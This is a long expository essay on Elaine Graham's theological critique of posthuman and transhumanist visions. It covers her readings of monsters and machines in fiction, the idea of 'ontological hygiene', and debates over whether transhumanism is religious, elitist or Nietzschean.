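# Elaine Graham's theological critique of posthuman and transhumanist visions

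## Elaine Graham and the idea of the post/human

Elaine Graham (born 1959) is a British theologian who writes about religion in public life, gender, and how new technologies affect people's idea of what a human being is. Her main work on technology is *Representations of the Post/Human* (2002), a study of monsters, aliens and machines in legend, fiction and laboratory science. In that book, and in articles over the next twenty years, she argues that "the human" has always been a category that people make and dispute. Building on this claim, she argues that transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to overcome ageing, death and the limits of intelligence, contains a hidden religious wish to escape the body, and she proposes instead a theology that looks for the sacred in material things.

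Graham came to theology from social science, with a degree in sociology and economic and social history from Bristol. She worked for the Student Christian Movement, and in 1988 began teaching social and pastoral theology at Manchester. She wrote her doctorate on gender, having noticed people in the churches' debate over ordaining women say that women priests would bring "feminine" qualities to the ministry. She wanted to know what assumptions lay behind the word. In her 2002 book she asks much the same question about the word "human". By then she held Manchester's Samuel Ferguson chair of Social and Pastoral Theology. She moved to the University of Chester in 2009, and the British Academy elected her a fellow in 2021. She is now emeritus, and her University of Chester staff page, *Canon Prof Elaine Graham*, describes her current project as a study of Don Cupitt, the Cambridge theologian who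 held that Christianity does not need belief in a personal, metaphysical God.

### A theologian at the cinema

Practical theology starts from how people live and act, and reflects on belief from there. For most of the twentieth century, British practical theology amounted to training for clergy, in which students learned doctrine first and picked up some hints on applying it later. Graham belongs to a generation that reversed the order. She holds that practice is a source of theological understanding as well as the place where people test it. In her view, faith exists first as things people do, such as care, worship and hospitality, and only afterwards as written doctrine.

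If that is right, a theologian must study what people do, using whatever tools other disciplines offer, and no part of culture is excluded. In *Technology and Theology (or Lack Thereof)*, a review of the book for *Science Fiction Studies*, Javier Martínez (2004) reports that Graham names Ronald Preston as a main influence. Preston, an earlier holder of the Manchester chair, had brought together Christian ethics and economics, and Graham wanted to do something similar with science and technology. Her material includes the Jewish legend of the golem, Fritz Lang's *Metropolis*, two *Star Trek* series and the Human Genome Project.

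Graham discusses films and laboratories in the same book because they influence each other. In the mid-twentieth century, stories about space travel and medical machines raised public expectations of science, and the hopes and fears that real research provoked shaped the stories in turn. Graham's *Frankensteins and Cyborgs* (2003) extends the point to scientific metaphor, which she argues helps to shape expectations, makes some choices look normal and creates needs. A film may be quite good evidence of what people are ready to want from a technology, even though it is poor evidence of what the technology can do.

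Theologians in the tradition of Karl Barth distrust this way of working because they think a theology that borrows its picture of reality from other disciplines will end up accommodating itself to them. Graham answers that Christian belief has always developed in exchange with the culture around it. Their concern is still a fair one to keep in mind with the 2002 book, since Martínez, whose review gives no sign that he follows Barth, found far more cultural theory in it than theology.

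### Why a slash

In popular use, "posthuman" means a successor to humans, such as a genetically enhanced person, an android, or a mind running on a computer. Graham instead uses "post/human" to acknowledge that human nature has always been "as much a piece of human artifice" as anything else people have invented, an explanation Martínez quotes from page 37 of the book. In this sense, people are already post/human without brain implants, and new technologies make the artifice visible. In *Cyborg or Goddess?*, Graham (2021) similarly argues that putting "post" in front of "human" marks the category as a construction with porous borders.

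How much this commits her to depends on how literally one takes "artifice". On a modest reading, which is hard to deny, people in different times and places have drawn the line around humanity differently, and for reasons that were often self-interested. On a strong reading, there are no facts about human beings apart from where people draw that line, which seems wrong, since nobody invented the length of a human pregnancy. Graham's 2021 wording falls somewhere between the two. She refuses to fix a human essence "independent of an account of humanity's co-evolution" with its surroundings and tools. There may well be truths about what humans are like, but they will be truths about a creature that cooks, writes and wears spectacles. This middle reading is easier to defend than the strong one, which her argument doesn't obviously require.

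If people made the category of the human, they also have to maintain it. Graham calls this maintenance *ontological hygiene* (ontology is the study of what kinds of things exist), meaning the practice of keeping humans cleanly separate from animals, machines and other beings. One such boundary separates people, who are born, have feelings and may not be owned, from machines, which are manufactured, unfeeling and owned. Graham's 2015 entry for the website Critical Posthumanism uses the example of the replicants in the film *Blade Runner*, manufactured androids that behave like people and that hardly anyone can tell from organic humans. Anyone who meets a replicant must either count a manufactured thing as human or find a reason not to. If that reason can't be anything the replicant does, it starts to look like a rule invented to exclude it.

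Graham lists subordinate cultures alongside animals and machines among the "others" against which the West defined its ideal human. On her account, the same way of thinking that excludes robots has also excluded people.

The idea that blurring the boundary between human and non-human might be welcome comes largely from Donna Haraway, the American theorist who published her "Cyborg Manifesto" in 1985. A cyborg is a hybrid of organism and machine. Haraway uses it partly to describe how people in technological societies already live, and partly as a figure for identities that have no pure origin and no lost natural wholeness to mourn. She acknowledged that the cyborg had military and industrial origins, but she thought people could find some freedom in having no purity to defend.

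### Two things called posthumanism

The term "posthumanism" is confusing because it covers two bodies of thought that disagree about nearly everything. Graham (2021) describes one of them, transhumanism, as an extension of humanism. It takes its idea of the human being from the Enlightenment: a rational, self-governing individual who is always improving. In this view, those qualities make someone a person, so a technology that increases them adds to personhood and cannot threaten it. Transhumanism treats nature both as the source of ageing, risk and decay and as material that people may rework as they please.

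Critical posthumanism questions the fixed boundary between human and nonhuman but does not aim to enhance anyone. Its adherents doubt that the Enlightenment individual ever existed. The cultural theorist Stefan Herbrechter (2024), in *(Un)Learning to Be Human*, traces the school to a reading group of doctoral students in Cardiff around 1996 and calls it the "ongoing deconstruction of humanism". He says it has nothing to do with transcending the human or preparing for a superhuman intelligence.

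Transhumanists and critical posthumanists can interpret the same hearing implant differently. A transhumanist can regard it as an upgrade that gives the same self-directing individual better hearing. A critical posthumanist will see another example of how human senses and memory have always depended partly on tools, and may ask who decided that the implant counts as "enhancement" when reading glasses do not. The two therefore disagree about humanity's past at least as much as about its future.

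Graham sympathizes with the critical school, though she is not always consistent about its claim. Early in the 2021 article she writes that being human "has never come naturally", which fits the view that the self-sufficient individual was always a fiction. Three pages later she writes that everyday dependence on advanced technology "renders the classical humanist subject obsolete", which suggests that such an individual once existed. The sentence Martínez quotes from page 37 is better, because technology makes the belief in that individual obsolete, not the individual.

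### Fear and enthusiasm

According to Martínez, Graham places every response to technology somewhere between *technophobia* (resistance to technology and the changes it brings) and *technophilia* (uncritical adoption of technology and its promises). In her 2003 article, she calls these attitudes "endangerment" and "promise". Her examples in the 2015 entry are the people who oppose stem-cell research or IVF as "playing God", and the early internet enthusiasts who spoke of cyberspace as a heavenly place, free of the flesh.

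Graham's idea of the post/human leads her to reject both the fear that technology will spoil human nature and the hope that it will perfect it. Both views tend to treat human nature as finished and technology as something that arrives from outside. *In Whose Image?* (2006) argues that both also rest on an unstated judgement about what human beings are for. Graham proposes instead that humanity "co-evolves" with its tools, changing them and being changed by them. She also objects on political grounds. People who talk about what "technology" is doing to "us" easily forget that somebody is choosing, so she asks whose interests set the priorities and who will be entitled to the rewards.

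This argument works well against people who fear or welcome technology as such. It is much weaker against someone who fears a particular pesticide because it poisons farm workers. That worry requires no theory of human nature, and a species can co-evolve with its tools in harmful ways. The idea of co-evolution rules out two poor arguments, that we should refuse a technology because it is unnatural and that we should accept one because it completes us, but it provides no way to decide which technologies to refuse.

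### Does anyone need the word?

Martínez doubted that the term "post/human" was necessary. He did not dispute that human nature is a cultural product, but he said everyone in the field already accepted this, and he asked whether they needed "yet another way of referring to" the socially constructed subject (the theorists' word for the self that thinks and acts). Haraway, Sandra Harding and N. Katherine Hayles had already covered much of this, and sixty pages into the book he had found nothing that other writers hadn't said decades before. He also thought Graham had introduced the term too hastily, with cursory remarks on a David Cronenberg film, the genome project and genetically engineered food, and too little argument for it.

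In *Post/Human Conditions*, Graham (2004) observed that those who announce a posthuman future have several different futures in mind, which rest on different philosophical, political and theological ideas of what a human is. She gave "post/human" a more definite use, as a "critical device" to alert people to the choices and values in their dealings with technology. This is a stronger defence than the one Martínez found in the book, because it turns a thesis into a procedure. A reader can agree that human nature is socially constructed and do nothing further, but can apply the device to each new forecast by asking what the forecaster takes a human to be and whom the forecast leaves out.

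Martínez could fairly write of "what we all understand" in a journal of science fiction criticism, but Graham was addressing the ethics of biotechnology, where there was no such agreement. In *Bioethics after Posthumanism*, Graham (2004) responds to three books of the period, by Francis Fukuyama, Gregory Stock and Jürgen Habermas, which all raise the question of what part human nature should play in moral argument. Fukuyama, for one, wanted regulation to protect it. The idea that humanity is constructed was contentious for that audience. Graham also suggests, unexpectedly, calling nature itself "post/human", as a way of saying that it has an integrity conferred by God and is more than raw material for science.

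None of this quite answers Martínez on the punctuation, since a device for exposing values could have any name. The best case for the slash comes from another cultural theorist, Neil Badmington (2004), in *Post, oblique, human* ("oblique" is another name for the slash). He starts from Graham's observation that human-centred thinking is in crisis yet still passes for common sense. If so, a plain "posthuman" would wrongly imply that such thinking is over. Badmington instead proposes "obliquing" humanism, working through its contradictions so that the post/human keeps disrupting it without ever simply replacing it. The slash therefore marks a real difference in meaning from "posthuman".

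The spelling "post/human" seems to have only partly caught on. Herbrechter uses it in a chapter title, but mostly he makes Badmington's point without the slash, by insisting that nobody can simply leave the humanist tradition behind. He calls Graham's book important and "often unfairly neglected", in a footnote that gets its title slightly wrong. Graham writes "posthuman" through most of her 2021 article and leaves the slash to a footnote, so Martínez was probably right that the field could manage without it. Graham's other coinage, "ontological hygiene", has done better. Herbrechter uses it, and credits her, when he describes how Western thought policed the border between human and nonhuman.

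## What stories about monsters and machines say about being human

Most of Graham's evidence that people make and maintain the category of the human comes from stories about creatures who almost belong to it. If a culture defines the human by what it excludes, a storyteller can test the definition by inventing a creature that fits on neither side, such as Frankenstein's creature, who is assembled from corpses but reads Milton. The way other characters treat the creature reveals the criteria they were already using to decide who counts as human.

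Tammy Powley, who reviewed Graham's 2002 book for the journal *Rhizomes*, explains that Graham cares less about whether a creature is portrayed accurately than about how people came to invent it.

### Foucault and the study of monsters

Graham takes the historical side of her method from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. His *genealogy* is a history of something that seems not to have one, such as madness or sexuality. A genealogist of madness looks for the time when doctors and magistrates began sorting people by it, and asks what power the sorting gave them rather than what madness really is. Foucault treated "man" in the same way, as a fairly recent invention. Graham likewise asks who has drawn the line around humanity, and with what results. She also borrows his term *bio-power*, for control over people through the sciences of human life, and applies it to the medical management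 of childbirth. Genealogy alone can't show that a boundary is wrong, because one with a disreputable history may still be in the right place.

Teratology, the study of monsters, has in modern times been a branch of medicine. Genealogies of Modernity's *Monstrosity and Modernity* summarises the view of Georges Canguilhem, a French historian of science, that teratology and embryology took away the monster's connection with the divine by explaining monsters as deformities or failures of growth in the womb. Graham returns to the older question of what monsters mean. In a passage that Martínez quotes, she writes that such creatures mark "the fault-lines of exemplary and normative humanity". Her cases divide roughly into those about who counts as human at all ("normative") and those about who counts as a good specimen ("exemplary").

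### The creature who could talk

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the scientist Victor Frankenstein brings a creature to life and abandons him. The creature teaches himself to speak and read, and he wants company, but people who see him scream, run or attack. Shelley gave him love, loyalty and imagination, but later film versions mostly silence him, as Graham notes in her entry for Critical Posthumanism. Graham thinks his eloquence is essential, because she locates his monstrosity in "the mismatch between physical ugliness and intellectual beauty". Neither ugliness nor eloquence alone would challenge people's idea of the human. The creature has reason and speech, which philosophers have usually named as the marks of humanity, but people reject him because of how he looks.

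The literary critic Andrew Bartlett argues that several critics, Graham among them, make too little of how universally Frankenstein's creature repels people. An old man runs from his breakfast, village children shriek, and the creature is terrified by his own reflection in a pool. Bartlett takes this unanimity as outward proof that the creature is not human, and concludes that he represents no human group. Bartlett also thinks that readers who make the creature a symbol of a persecuted people end up justifying his revenge on innocent bystanders.

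Bartlett is right that a creature who kills a child makes an awkward symbol of the oppressed. His argument that everyone recoils from the creature is much weaker, because it assumes that anyone who provokes this reaction is not human, and Graham wants to question that inference. Two scenes that Bartlett discusses also support her. The blind father of the De Lacey family receives the creature kindly until his sighted son comes in, and near the end the ship's captain asks the creature to stay just after shutting his eyes. Bartlett replies that the blind man would also have been horrified once he had heard the whole story. He may be right, but Shelley's novel doesn't show this.

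A better objection is that if everyone recoils from the creature, whatever their upbringing, *Frankenstein* may be about a reflex all humans share and reveal little about the rules of one culture. The novel can't settle this, because nearly all of Shelley's characters are Europeans of the same period, and one Englishwoman invented them all.

### A man of clay

In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay figure that a learned man brings to life with sacred words. Graham follows the legend through centuries of retelling and uses it to ask how far people are free to emulate God's creativity. This gives her a different starting point from *Frankenstein*, which people usually read as a warning against "playing God", because the golem's maker may be a pious man who imitates God using God's own language.

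The golem legend also suits Graham's method surprisingly well. In an early version, in the Babylonian Talmud, the sage Rava makes a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no answer, and tells him to return to dust. Rava's man is rejected because he can't speak, though he apparently looks human, whereas Shelley's creature can speak but is rejected for his appearance.

Martínez calls the golem chapter one of the most fascinating in the book but says it doesn't belong there, because its lessons in occult history distract from the main argument. Powley, by contrast, treats the golem and Frankenstein's creature as the two models of exclusion that Graham relies on throughout. Martínez's main complaint is that the book lacks theology, so he was perhaps too quick to reject a chapter so full of religious material.

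### Two members of the crew

Data, an android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994), does not horrify his shipmates. They like him, although in one episode a hearing has to decide whether their employer owns him. He wants to become more human, and Graham examines what he thinks that requires. She argues that the series celebrates "a humanity defined by a unitary high culture untroubled by cultural difference", with Captain Picard, a Frenchman with a British accent, as its model. Data is trying to meet a standard of "White, rational masculinity". On Graham's reading, the series rewards conformity even though it professes to value infinite diversity.

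Martínez agreed with Graham about Data, and the "high culture" part is easy to support, since Data plays the violin and acts in Shakespeare. "Rational masculinity" needs more argument, because Data is more rational than anyone on the ship but lacks feeling, which the tradition Graham criticises has more often assigned to women. Graham recognises that the series promotes a balance of reason and emotion, but this balance makes its ideal of humanity less one-sided than her phrase suggests.

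Graham is much kinder to *Star Trek: Voyager* (1995–2001), in which a ship is stranded far from the Federation, the interstellar state its crew serve. This distance "diminishes the power of external authority", which gives Seven of Nine room to become human in a different way from the android Data. The Borg, a collective of linked cyborgs, absorbed Seven when she was a child. Among the crew she learns the value of belonging, which Graham treats as the most human thing of all.

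Martínez was not convinced, though he didn't say why. One reason for doubt is that Seven already belonged to the Borg, far more completely than anyone can belong to a ship's crew, and the captain cut her off against her will. If belonging made people human, the captain harmed her. Viewers can see this as a rescue only if they prefer the kind of belonging in which each member keeps a separate self, and that preference comes from the same liberal humanism that Graham criticises in the case of Data. Powley had wanted more about Seven, whom she thought the best example of the conflict between technology and humanity, and a longer reading might have dealt with this problem.

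In *GATTACA* (1997), which Graham compares with the Human Genome Project, the outsider is a human rather than a hybrid. Vincent is "ambitious but biologically flawed", and to travel into space he has to borrow the identity of a man with better genes. He would pass as normal in any cinema audience, but his society has redefined normal in a way that excludes him.

### The replicant as saviour

In her entry for Critical Posthumanism, Graham adds a religious pattern to these cases. Storytellers often give the creature that fits no category an innocence or virtue that teaches the humans something, or even saves them. Her main example is Roy Batty, the leader of the escaped replicants in *Blade Runner* (1982), who is well read and ruthless and kills the man who made him. At the end, Graham writes, he "sacrifices his own life, Christ-like", to save his enemy, although his lack of moral sense ought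 to prove that he can't rise above his programming.

The director, Ridley Scott, used Christian imagery, with a nail through Batty's hand and a dove at his death, but the plot fits it less well. Batty is already near the end of the four-year lifespan his makers gave him when he pulls the man hunting him back from a ledge, so he isn't giving up his life in exchange for anyone's. Mercy is probably a better word than sacrifice, and it is enough for Graham's purpose, because the audience has seen a manufactured being do something that many people would call the best of humanity.

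### Has science fiction found religion?

In *The Final Frontier?*, Graham (2014) told a research seminar that science fiction was becoming more sympathetic to faith. She developed the argument in a book chapter of the same title (Graham, 2015). In older stories, science defeats superstition, and an advanced society has no use for gods. Graham suggests that film and television may now be moving towards a postsecular outlook, in which religion still gets in the way of progress but is also an inescapable part of becoming fully human. She doesn't think the genre has given up its secular values. She explains the shift partly by saying that people have left the churches without losing interest in spiritual questions, and that popular culture has become one of the "most vivid vehicles of re-enchantment", a phrase quoted in *Upload, Cyber-Spirituality and the Quest for Immortality in Contemporary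 Science-Fiction Film* (Magerstädt, 2024).

Other critics give many examples of religion in science fiction. Gizmodo's *God Is Our Space Pilot* credits *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine* with a huge leap forward in bringing religion into the genre through its "Prophets", whom viewers could explain in secular terms for most of the series. City Journal's *How Science Fiction Found Religion* cites *The Matrix*, whose hero dies for a friend and then comes back to life.

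A shift is harder to show. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Religion*, much early speculative fiction grew out of the religious imagination, and mystical themes returned once writers were free of the pulp magazines' taboos. America's *Science Fiction and Religion* (1980) already found religion in some of the best novels and stories of the 1970s. Graham is writing about the screen, so printed fiction doesn't refute her. But *Blade Runner* came out thirty-three years before her chapter, which opens with Brian Aldiss's argument that science fiction began with *Frankenstein*, whose creature compares himself with Adam and Satan. A reviewer in Strange Horizons complained that Douglas Cowan's book on transcendence in science fiction, which Graham cites, mostly lacked historical perspective, and Graham's claim of a shift needs some too.

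She also reasons partly in the other direction, from society to fiction. In the chapter's abstract, she says it is "reasonable to expect" that science fiction would reflect the resurgence of religion. That may well be reasonable, but then the films can't serve as independent evidence for the resurgence. Science fiction audiences also still seem to favor secular explanations. The novelist Ada Palmer, in the University of Chicago Divinity School's *Treating the Divine in Science Fiction*, describes how hard it is to convince them that a miracle is a miracle and not the work of aliens or advanced technology, a problem *Battlestar Galactica* had.

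Graham says that stories about monsters and machines often grasp "indiscriminately at whatever religious archetypes are to hand". Magerstädt similarly calls the treatment of religion in more recent films and series eclectic and superficial. In the series *Upload* (2020–), for example, a company sells places in a digital heaven, where residents can have somewhere to worship much as they can choose the season outside their window.

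### What a few stories can show

Martínez also found the *Frankenstein* chapter unoriginal, calling it well written but "nothing more than a traditional close reading". An unoriginal reading can still be correct, but he also wanted the chapter to make more use of the idea of the post/human. That criticism is more awkward because it suggests that most of the chapter could stand without the idea.

Martínez's criticism of Graham's pages on cyberpunk, the science fiction of hackers and implants that William Gibson made famous in the 1980s, is more damaging. Graham presents cyberpunk as a rebellion against commercial science fiction and its humanist utopias. Martínez objected that she had spent the previous chapter criticising the same culture's wish to escape the body. She also ignored critics who place cyberpunk firmly within the genre's traditions, and judging whether it was a rebellion requires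 knowing many ordinary examples of the genre. She passed over the sexism of many cyberpunk novels by men, too. Heather Walton's response to Graham's work, *The Gender of the Cyborg* (2004), does ask whether images of cyborgs confirm or challenge the rules of gender.

How much this matters depends on what Graham wants the stories to prove. One famous story is enough to show that a certain way of sorting humans from others exists and how it works. For that, she doesn't need a representative sample or evidence that Shelley intended the lesson. She would need far more evidence to show that a criterion is typical of "the West" or that a genre is changing. A close reading also can't establish what audiences took from a film.

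Her choice of creatures also affects her conclusions. Most of them are articulate outsiders who want to be accepted. Bartlett contrasts Shelley's creature with the Beast People in H. G. Wells's *The Island of Dr. Moreau*, animals whom a scientist tortures into half-human form and who return to being animals without complaint. A critic who began with Wells might conclude that the cruelty is in forcing others to be human, and that excluding them does no harm.

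Graham's method may also fit any story, whatever happens in it. She sees exclusion when villagers drive a creature out and conformity when a crew welcomes an android. It is hard to think of anything Data's shipmates could have done that would count against her reading. Her approval of *Voyager* shows that she allows exceptions, but she would have to say in advance what counts as one.

*Cyborg Politics and Economic Realities* (2004), another response to the book, examines the economic setting of cyborg culture. *The Post/Human Condition*, a university course page on Robo Culture Wiki, pursues a similar question through *RoboCop*, in which a company rebuilds a murdered policeman as an armed machine. He starts as a monster, and the page argues that by the time he has slowly recovered his humanity, the audience has half forgiven the company. Viewers can stop asking who owns a creature when they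 become absorbed in whether it is human.

Magerstädt applies Graham's questions about religion and the boundaries of the human to newer work, and some of her examples fit Graham's method very well. In *Simulant* (2023), an android replica of a dead man tells a policeman he has fatally wounded that few people believe in the soul any more, yet the same people still consider him inferior. They still apply the old criterion though they no longer accept its justification, as Graham's account would predict. *Ex Machina* (2014) is harder to fit to Graham's method. Its android, Ava, appears to be the victim of the man who built her, but then turns on the one person who cared about her, apparently without concern. Audiences who had learned from Shelley's creature and Roy Batty to look for a noble soul inside the machine would have trusted her too.

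## The case against transhumanism

Unlike the android Data, who wants to become human, transhumanists as Graham reads them hope technology will free them from the painful parts of being human. She makes her main case against them in *‘Nietzsche Gets a Modem’* (2002), an article in *Literature and Theology* that shares its title with the seventh chapter of her book. Arthur Kroker and Michael Weinstein had used the phrase in the title of a 1994 essay. Martínez, who found much of Graham's book unoriginal, thought the seventh chapter was perhaps its most engaging.

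Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. Transhumanists long for invulnerability, incorporeality (existence without a body) and omniscience.
2. These longings copy one particular image of God, as a ruler who has no body, knows everything and cannot suffer.
3. Transhumanists present the longings as everyone's, although only some people have them.
4. This hides whose desires set the priorities of technology, and who goes without.

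If she is right, transhumanists are doing theology and politics while believing that they are only making forecasts about machines.

### Do transhumanists want to be God?

Max More, the philosopher who gave the word "transhumanism" its present meaning, wrote an open letter to Mother Nature, which Johnson (2022) quotes in *Infinite Monkeys*, a thesis on Nietzsche and immortality. More complains that nature makes people age and die and gave the sharpest senses to other animals. He promises that humans will add a "metabrain" to the neocortex and will "no longer tolerate the tyranny of aging and death". The letter is fairly good evidence of a wish to be invulnerable. It is weaker evidence of a wish to be omniscient, since better senses and a bigger memory fall far short of omniscience, and no evidence of a wish to be incorporeal, since More wants to add to his brain rather than leave it.

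The clearest case of incorporeality is uploading, the proposal to copy a person's mind into a computer. In *Nietzsche, the Overhuman and the Posthuman*, Hauskeller (2010) writes that transhumanists generally regard the organic body as replaceable. But an uploaded mind would still need a machine to run on, and machines overheat and lose power. People who hope for uploading want to leave only flesh behind, not all matter. Invulnerability raises a similar difficulty. In *Vulnerable Cyborgs*, Coeckelbergh argues that transhumanism must fail to the extent that it aims at invulnerability, but adds that transhumanists themselves will agree that no enhancement can protect anyone completely.

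Graham could reply that longing for something differs from planning for it, and that people can long for perfect safety while knowing they won't get it. That is true, but a milder longing for safety also leads people to wear seat belts. Her description fits the movement's most ambitious hopes and is less informative about its more modest ones.

The claim about God is harder to test. In the 2021 article, Graham describes an "immutable, dispassionate deity" in whose image people yearn for disembodied transcendence, and in the book she adds immortality and omnipotence to the attributes they want. There is certainly a resemblance, but it doesn't show that transhumanists' wishes came from this image. Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) begins with Gilgamesh, a Sumerian king who goes looking for immortality. He had no Christian God to imitate and didn't object to having a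 body, so people can evidently want immortality without a theological model.

Bostrom's history also contains some support for Graham, though he presents it as a history of humanism. He claims Pico della Mirandola's *Oration on the Dignity of Man* (1486) as an ancestor, and quotes a passage in which God tells man that he has no ready-made form and may choose to rise to "the superior orders whose life is divine". That passage makes it hard to maintain that transhumanism's ancestry is entirely secular. Graham's genealogy is probably right about the wish to become a higher kind of being, but it isn't needed to explain the wish to live longer.

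### Whose wishes, and whose water?

Transhumanists have often spoken for the whole species. When the biologist Julian Huxley proposed the word "transhumanism" in 1957, he wanted humanity to transcend itself "in its entirety". Graham calls this kind of claim universalisation. In the chapter, she asks whose desires "fuel the priorities of technoscience" and who will get to take part in the post/human future.

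Graham calls the transhumanist vision "a cybernetic version of social Darwinism". Social Darwinism was the nineteenth-century doctrine that applied the survival of the fittest to human societies, which made the position of those on top look natural. Martínez reports that Graham traces transhumanist rhetoric to the pseudo-scientific racism of that period. In the new version, postbiological people would rule because they had better minds. The article adds that talk of transcendence hides a "technocratic consumerism" that fails to address the global consequences of new technology.

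The chapter supports this charge with two facts. Over 93 percent of internet users came from the richest 20 percent of nations. The "technologically rudimentary" job of giving everyone clean water had not been done, even as people in rich countries imagined downloading their minds.

The first of these facts is now out of date. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications, estimated that about three quarters of the world's people were online in 2025. If the richest nations hold a fifth of the world's people, they can account for only a little over a quarter of users, even if everyone in them is online. The second fact is less out of date. The World Health Organization and UNICEF estimated that about 2.1 billion people still lacked safely managed drinking water in 2024, meaning clean water at home whenever they need it.

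Transhumanists can point to the internet figures, because a technology that once belonged almost entirely to the rich reached most of humanity within a generation. But phones spread partly because people could buy them one at a time, whereas water needs pipes that somebody has to pay for before anyone can drink. Graham's figures now support a narrower point than the one she made, which is that markets can spread a technology widely and still leave an older and more urgent need unmet.

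Graham's contrast between uploading and water works better as a question about attention than as a trade-off in spending. Nobody was cutting the water budget in 2002 to pay for uploading, and the same complaint could be made about spending on opera. As a question about attention, her case has become stronger. The Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology links many of the most powerful people at companies such as Google, PayPal and SpaceX with transhumanism, and what they want affects everyone else more than what the subscribers to a futurist mailing list wanted in the 1990s.

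Others had made the political charge before Graham. According to IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, the writer Paulina Borsook debated More on *Wired*'s website in 1996 and accused him of selfishness, elitism and escapism. A year later the critic Mark Dery mocked the "body-loathing" of More's group, the extropians, who were the best-known transhumanists of the decade. Goertzel writes in *The Extropian Creed* that the vast majority of extropians wanted to abolish all or nearly all government. He also describes a "somewhat disturbing" exchange in which Dery asked the roboticist Hans Moravec, a hero of the movement, about the social and economic effects of his robots. Moravec thought these effects largely irrelevant because the robots would leave people behind anyway, a view that it seems reasonable to call "Social Darwinism".

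The name is less reasonable for Bostrom's view. He says that transhumanism has a "humanistic concern for the welfare of all humans" and other sentient beings. In his history, he acknowledges the eugenics programmes of the last century, under which some 64,000 people in the United States were forcibly sterilised. He and others conclude from these programmes that individuals, not a central authority, should choose their own enhancements. He also accepts that people differ widely about what their own perfection would be, which directly answers the charge of universalisation.

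But Bostrom's answer leaves the main part of Graham's complaint unaddressed. A rule against forced enhancement protects people from the state, but it doesn't lower the price of enhancements or settle who decides what laboratories work on. Whether his answer is acceptable depends on whether one expects enhancements to get cheap quickly or early buyers to make their advantage permanent. That disagreement is partly empirical, and an analysis of religious longings won't settle it.

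### Would Nietzsche have wanted a modem?

Graham denies that transhumanists share Friedrich Nietzsche's outlook. In *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, his prophet announces that man is something to overcome, and that the *Übermensch*, or overhuman, will be the meaning of the earth. Some transhumanists have understandably taken this as an early statement of their own programme. But Nietzsche attacked Christianity for despising the body and for locating everything valuable in another world. Graham argues that if transhumanists want to escape the body, they have kept the attitude he rejected, with a computer in place of heaven.

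Hauskeller was arguing with others, not defending Graham, but he supplies much of the evidence she needs. Nietzsche's overhuman knows himself to be "entirely body and nothing else". Nietzsche called pure spirit "pure folly" and the promise of personal immortality a "big lie". Johnson agrees that Nietzsche thought living for ever was neither desirable nor possible, and describes the transhumanist approach to death as "new chrome and neon furnishings for old monasteries". In *Nietzsche's Post-Human Imperative*, Babich reads Nietzsche as holding that belief in science has taken over from the ascetic ideal, the religious habit of denying this life for the sake of something higher. A transhumanist who trusts science to free him from his body would then be a recent example of the denial of life that Nietzsche regarded as an illness.

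The best-known argument on the other side comes from Sorgner (2009), in *Nietzsche, the Overhuman, and Transhumanism*. He points out that Nietzsche and the transhumanists both think species and values change, admire science and critical thinking, and want people to go beyond their present state. If all living things strive for power, as Nietzsche held, it is in their interest to enhance themselves. Sorgner therefore can't rule out that Nietzsche would have welcomed genetic engineering, although Nietzsche mostly talked about education. He also thinks that Nietzsche, unlike the transhumanists, explains why the overhuman matters, which is that it gives meaning to scientifically minded people who no longer believe in an afterlife.

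Sorgner takes the overhuman to be a new species, born to exceptional human parents once there are enough exceptional humans. Johnson objects that in *Ecce Homo* Nietzsche mocked the "learned cattle" who suspected him of Darwinism because of the overhuman. I find it hard to see how Sorgner's reading could be right given this passage, but his more general comparison doesn't depend on that reading.

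Surprisingly, Bostrom agrees with Graham on this point. He finds only "surface-level similarities" between transhumanism and Nietzsche, who had in mind the personal growth of a few exceptional individuals. He thinks transhumanism has at least as much in common with the liberal utilitarian John Stuart Mill.

But their reasons are nearly opposite. He thinks transhumanism is too humane and too attached to the Enlightenment to be Nietzschean, while she thinks it is too otherworldly.

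Transhumanists who claim Nietzsche as an influence are right historically. In *The Overhuman in the Transhuman*, More (2010) says with "complete confidence" that Nietzsche influenced the movement, because Nietzsche influenced him, and his founding essay of 1990 quotes Zarathustra. He also admits to being very selective. He rejects eternal recurrence, the idea that everything will happen again exactly as before, which Nietzsche thought inseparable from the overhuman and which leaves no room for progress. More's testimony doesn't refute Graham's claim, which is about whether transhumanists share Nietzsche's sensibility, because people can be deeply influenced by a book they only half understand.

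Carollo (2022), in *Nietzsche and Transhumanism*, thinks the debate has focused too much on whether the two philosophies are compatible, since ideas can influence people who don't adopt them consistently. He finds in both an impulse to make oneself divine. If he is right, transhumanists may share with Nietzsche the religious ambition that Graham treats as a betrayal of him. Zimmerman (2011), in *Last Man or Overman?*, argues that some transhumanist goals belong to Nietzsche's "last man", who wants comfort and safety, while others come closer to the overhuman. This position seems the most sensible, because Graham's denial that transhumanism is Nietzschean is convincing about uploading and immortality but much less so about the wish to keep outgrowing oneself.

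This denial is also in tension with the charge of social Darwinism, because each of Graham's two criticisms is fair to some transhumanists, but often not to the same ones. More describes a Nietzschean transhumanist as someone with no obligation to "the masses", who might still help them out of "overflowing personal power". Graham's political criticism best fits this kind of transhumanist. Nietzsche disliked immortality for "every Peter and Paul" partly because he thought it falsely implied that people were equal, so a transhumanist who wants to offer it to everyone is both un-Nietzschean and egalitarian.

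### Intelligence as pure form

Uploading makes sense only if a mind is something like a program, which stays the same whatever it runs on. Graham also found this idea in AI research. In a passage of her 2002 book that Martínez quotes, she writes that most of the field assumes "intelligence operates according to essential formal principles which transcend their specific material circumstances".

A critic might object that this assumption is false because intelligence needs a body. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made a similar argument around 1990, when he said that an intelligent system's representations had to be grounded in the physical world. A critic might instead object that the assumption involves a value judgment, because defining intelligence as formal reasoning means deciding which abilities count and which are incidental.

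Graham's sentence commits her only to the objection about values, because in it she describes what researchers assume, not what intelligence requires. It comes from a chapter about the power of representation, where she objects that the gene has wrongly come to stand for the essence of a human being. The parallel complaint about AI would be that one kind of reasoning has come to stand for the whole of intelligence. This reading also fits the 2004 article, where Graham offers "post/human" as a way of noticing the values in people's dealings with technology. Her sympathy for embodied life may incline her towards Brooks, but her argument doesn't depend on him.

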